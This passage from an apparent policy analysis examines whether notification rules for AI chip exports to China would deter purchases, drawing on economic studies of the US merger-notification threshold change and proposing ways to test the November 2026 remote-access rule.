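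The licence requirements of November 2026 had an effect before BIS had made many decisions. Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, and the Chinese AI company Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract to lease B300s, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Of the buyer's four choices, Moonshot chose to drop the purchase. It may have found computing power elsewhere, so the cancelled contract doesn't show how much it lost.

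### When small mergers no longer needed notice

The best evidence on notification itself comes from mergers. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then wait, usually for 30 days. If neither agency acts, the merger can go ahead. An agency with doubts can demand more documents, which extends the wait, but it has to go to court to block the deal.

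In February 2001 the United States raised the size threshold for merger notification to $50 million, which exempted many smaller mergers. Mergers that harmed competition remained illegal whatever their size, and the agencies could still investigate small ones, but they had to find out about them some other way. Because the change removed the notice and left the power to object in place, it is as close to an experiment on notification as a researcher could expect.

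In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann compared mergers between competitors with mergers between companies in different industries, before and after the change. Agencies rarely object to mergers across industries, so removing the notice requirement should hardly affect them. He also compared the newly exempt mergers with larger ones that still needed notice. Changes in the economy, such as the end of the technology boom in 2001, should have affected the groups in broadly similar ways.

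Investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors in that size range rose sharply compared with other mergers. Companies had apparently been holding back deals they expected the agencies to question. The agencies typically demand more documents for only 2 or 3 percent of notified mergers, so an observer in 2000 could easily have thought they approved mergers automatically.

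The study is limited because Wollmann identified competitors by industry codes, and two companies with the same code may sell different things or operate in different cities. More mergers between competitors also don't necessarily harm customers more. He studied that question among American dialysis clinics in *How to Get Away with Merger* (2020). When companies had to report a purchase that would reduce local competition, the Federal Trade Commission usually made them give up clinics. It rarely intervened when such purchases were exempt from reporting, and patients' care got worse after those exempt purchases. This is stronger evidence of harm, but it comes from one unusual industry in which two chains own most of the clinics.

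John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart found direct evidence that buyers shrink deals to avoid notification. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2023), they counted about 40 percent more mergers than expected just below the threshold. These deals tended to have contract terms that gave the companies more freedom to set a low official price. The finding supports Wollmann's view that companies care about avoiding notification, but it complicates his estimate, because some of the additional mergers below $50 million may have been slightly larger deals that were given a lower price and would have happened anyway.

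### How far the merger results apply to chips

The merger studies show that notice can deter purchases even when agencies seldom object. They can't show how much a notice rule would reduce AI chip purchases. Some differences between the two markets suggest the effect would be larger for chips than for mergers, and others suggest it would be smaller.

A notice rule would be weaker for chips than for mergers, for two reasons. Chip purchases are easier to hide, because a buyer can put 5,000 H200s in another company's name and move them in a few trucks, while a merged company has staff, customers and accounts that anyone can examine years later. A company that can't buy chips may also be able to rent them, whereas there is no close substitute for buying a competitor.

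However, the agency reviewing a chip sale has more power than one reviewing a merger. Under NAC it can refuse to confirm a notice without going to court or giving a reason. A seller that needs many other approvals from BIS also has more to lose by concealing one sale than two companies have by concealing a one-time merger. How much this deters anyone depends on whether officials want to use their power, and the Tencent approvals show that an administration may favour the sales it reviews.

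A test like Wollmann's needs a rule that changes for some purchases and not others, and records of both. The United States made such a change in 1999, when it stopped requiring notice for computers between 2,000 and 6,500 MTOPS, though Commerce still had to keep track of them for its visits. A researcher could have checked whether telecommunications companies and universities that had previously drawn objections started buying computers in the exempt range.

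The remote-access rule of November 2026 allows a similar test at its threshold of 12 million TPP. If the rule only moves purchases around, Chinese tenants should start splitting their rentals among unconnected operators. If it reduces purchases, the total computing power these tenants rent should fall compared with that of tenants the rule doesn't cover. The monthly reports omit these figures, so BIS would have to get them from the operators, ideally for the months before the rule as well as after it.
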